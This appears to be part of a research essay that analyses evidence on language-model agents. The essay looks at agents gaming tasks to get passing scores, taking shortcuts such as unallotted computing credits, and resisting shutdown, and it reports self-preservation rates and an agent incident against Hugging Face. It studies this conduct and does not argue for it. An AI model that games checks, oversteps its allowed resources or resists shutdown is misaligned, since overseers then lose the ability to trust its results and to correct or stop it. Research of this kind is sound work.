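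Instrumental reasoning and reward for finishing are harder to separate, since both predict more shortcuts when a model can't finish a task honestly. They can be distinguished when a model can pass a task without achieving what the user wanted. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents sought a passing score on tasks they believed were impossible, which suggests that training had made a passing score their goal. They then planned at length how to get it. So reward for finishing may explain the agents' goal, while instrumental reasoning explains the means they chose. The same combination seems to fit the office tasks, where models usually took the shortcut only after the official route had failed.

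The OLMo results are weak evidence against a simple version of the training explanation, in which any reward for correct answers makes the behaviour more common. The evidence is weak because a maths problem offers few shortcuts that a checking program would reward.

A more direct test would give models the same workspace, with spare computing credits, and vary only the assignment. Some would analyse an archive, some would render a film, and some would do a task for which the credits are useless. If models took the credits for the first two assignments but not the third, imitation would be a poor explanation. The same pattern across many unrelated assignments would be evidence of convergence.

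### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so ten models that behave alike are not ten independent observations. Suppose the behaviour of any two models has a correlation of ρ. For estimating an average, *n* models are then worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ is 0.5, ten models count as about 1.8 independent ones, and 23 models count as about 1.9. Adding more models never raises the number above 2. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but any positive correlation puts an upper limit on the number.

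The shared training text also includes fiction about rebellious machines and probably the work of Omohundro and Bostrom. A model may resist shutdown because it inferred that staying on is useful, or because it learned from this text that AI systems resist shutdown. We can't tell which from agreement between models. Even models with no text in common would all be language models, while the theorems cover agents as different as minimisers and random choosers.

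Differences between models are more informative, because shared text alone can't explain them. Two versions of Qwen3-30B have the same base model, but one has a self-preservation rate of 76.6% and the other, which was trained to reason at length, has a rate of 33.2%. OLMo's rate fell by three-quarters between its peak and its final version. On the office tasks, two Gemini models took the shortcut in about 17% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Later training can therefore change these tendencies a great deal, as we would expect if that training makes some goals much more likely than others.

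The differences between models don't consistently match differences in ability. The three most capable models Palisade tested resisted shutdown most, and the larger OLMo model had higher rates than the smaller one. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preservation rate of the 23 models despite scoring well on a difficult science test, and some much weaker models had very high rates.

A low rate in one of these studies could also mean many cases in practice. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%. At that rate, it would take shortcuts in about 180 of 10,000 similar runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the attack on Hugging Face.
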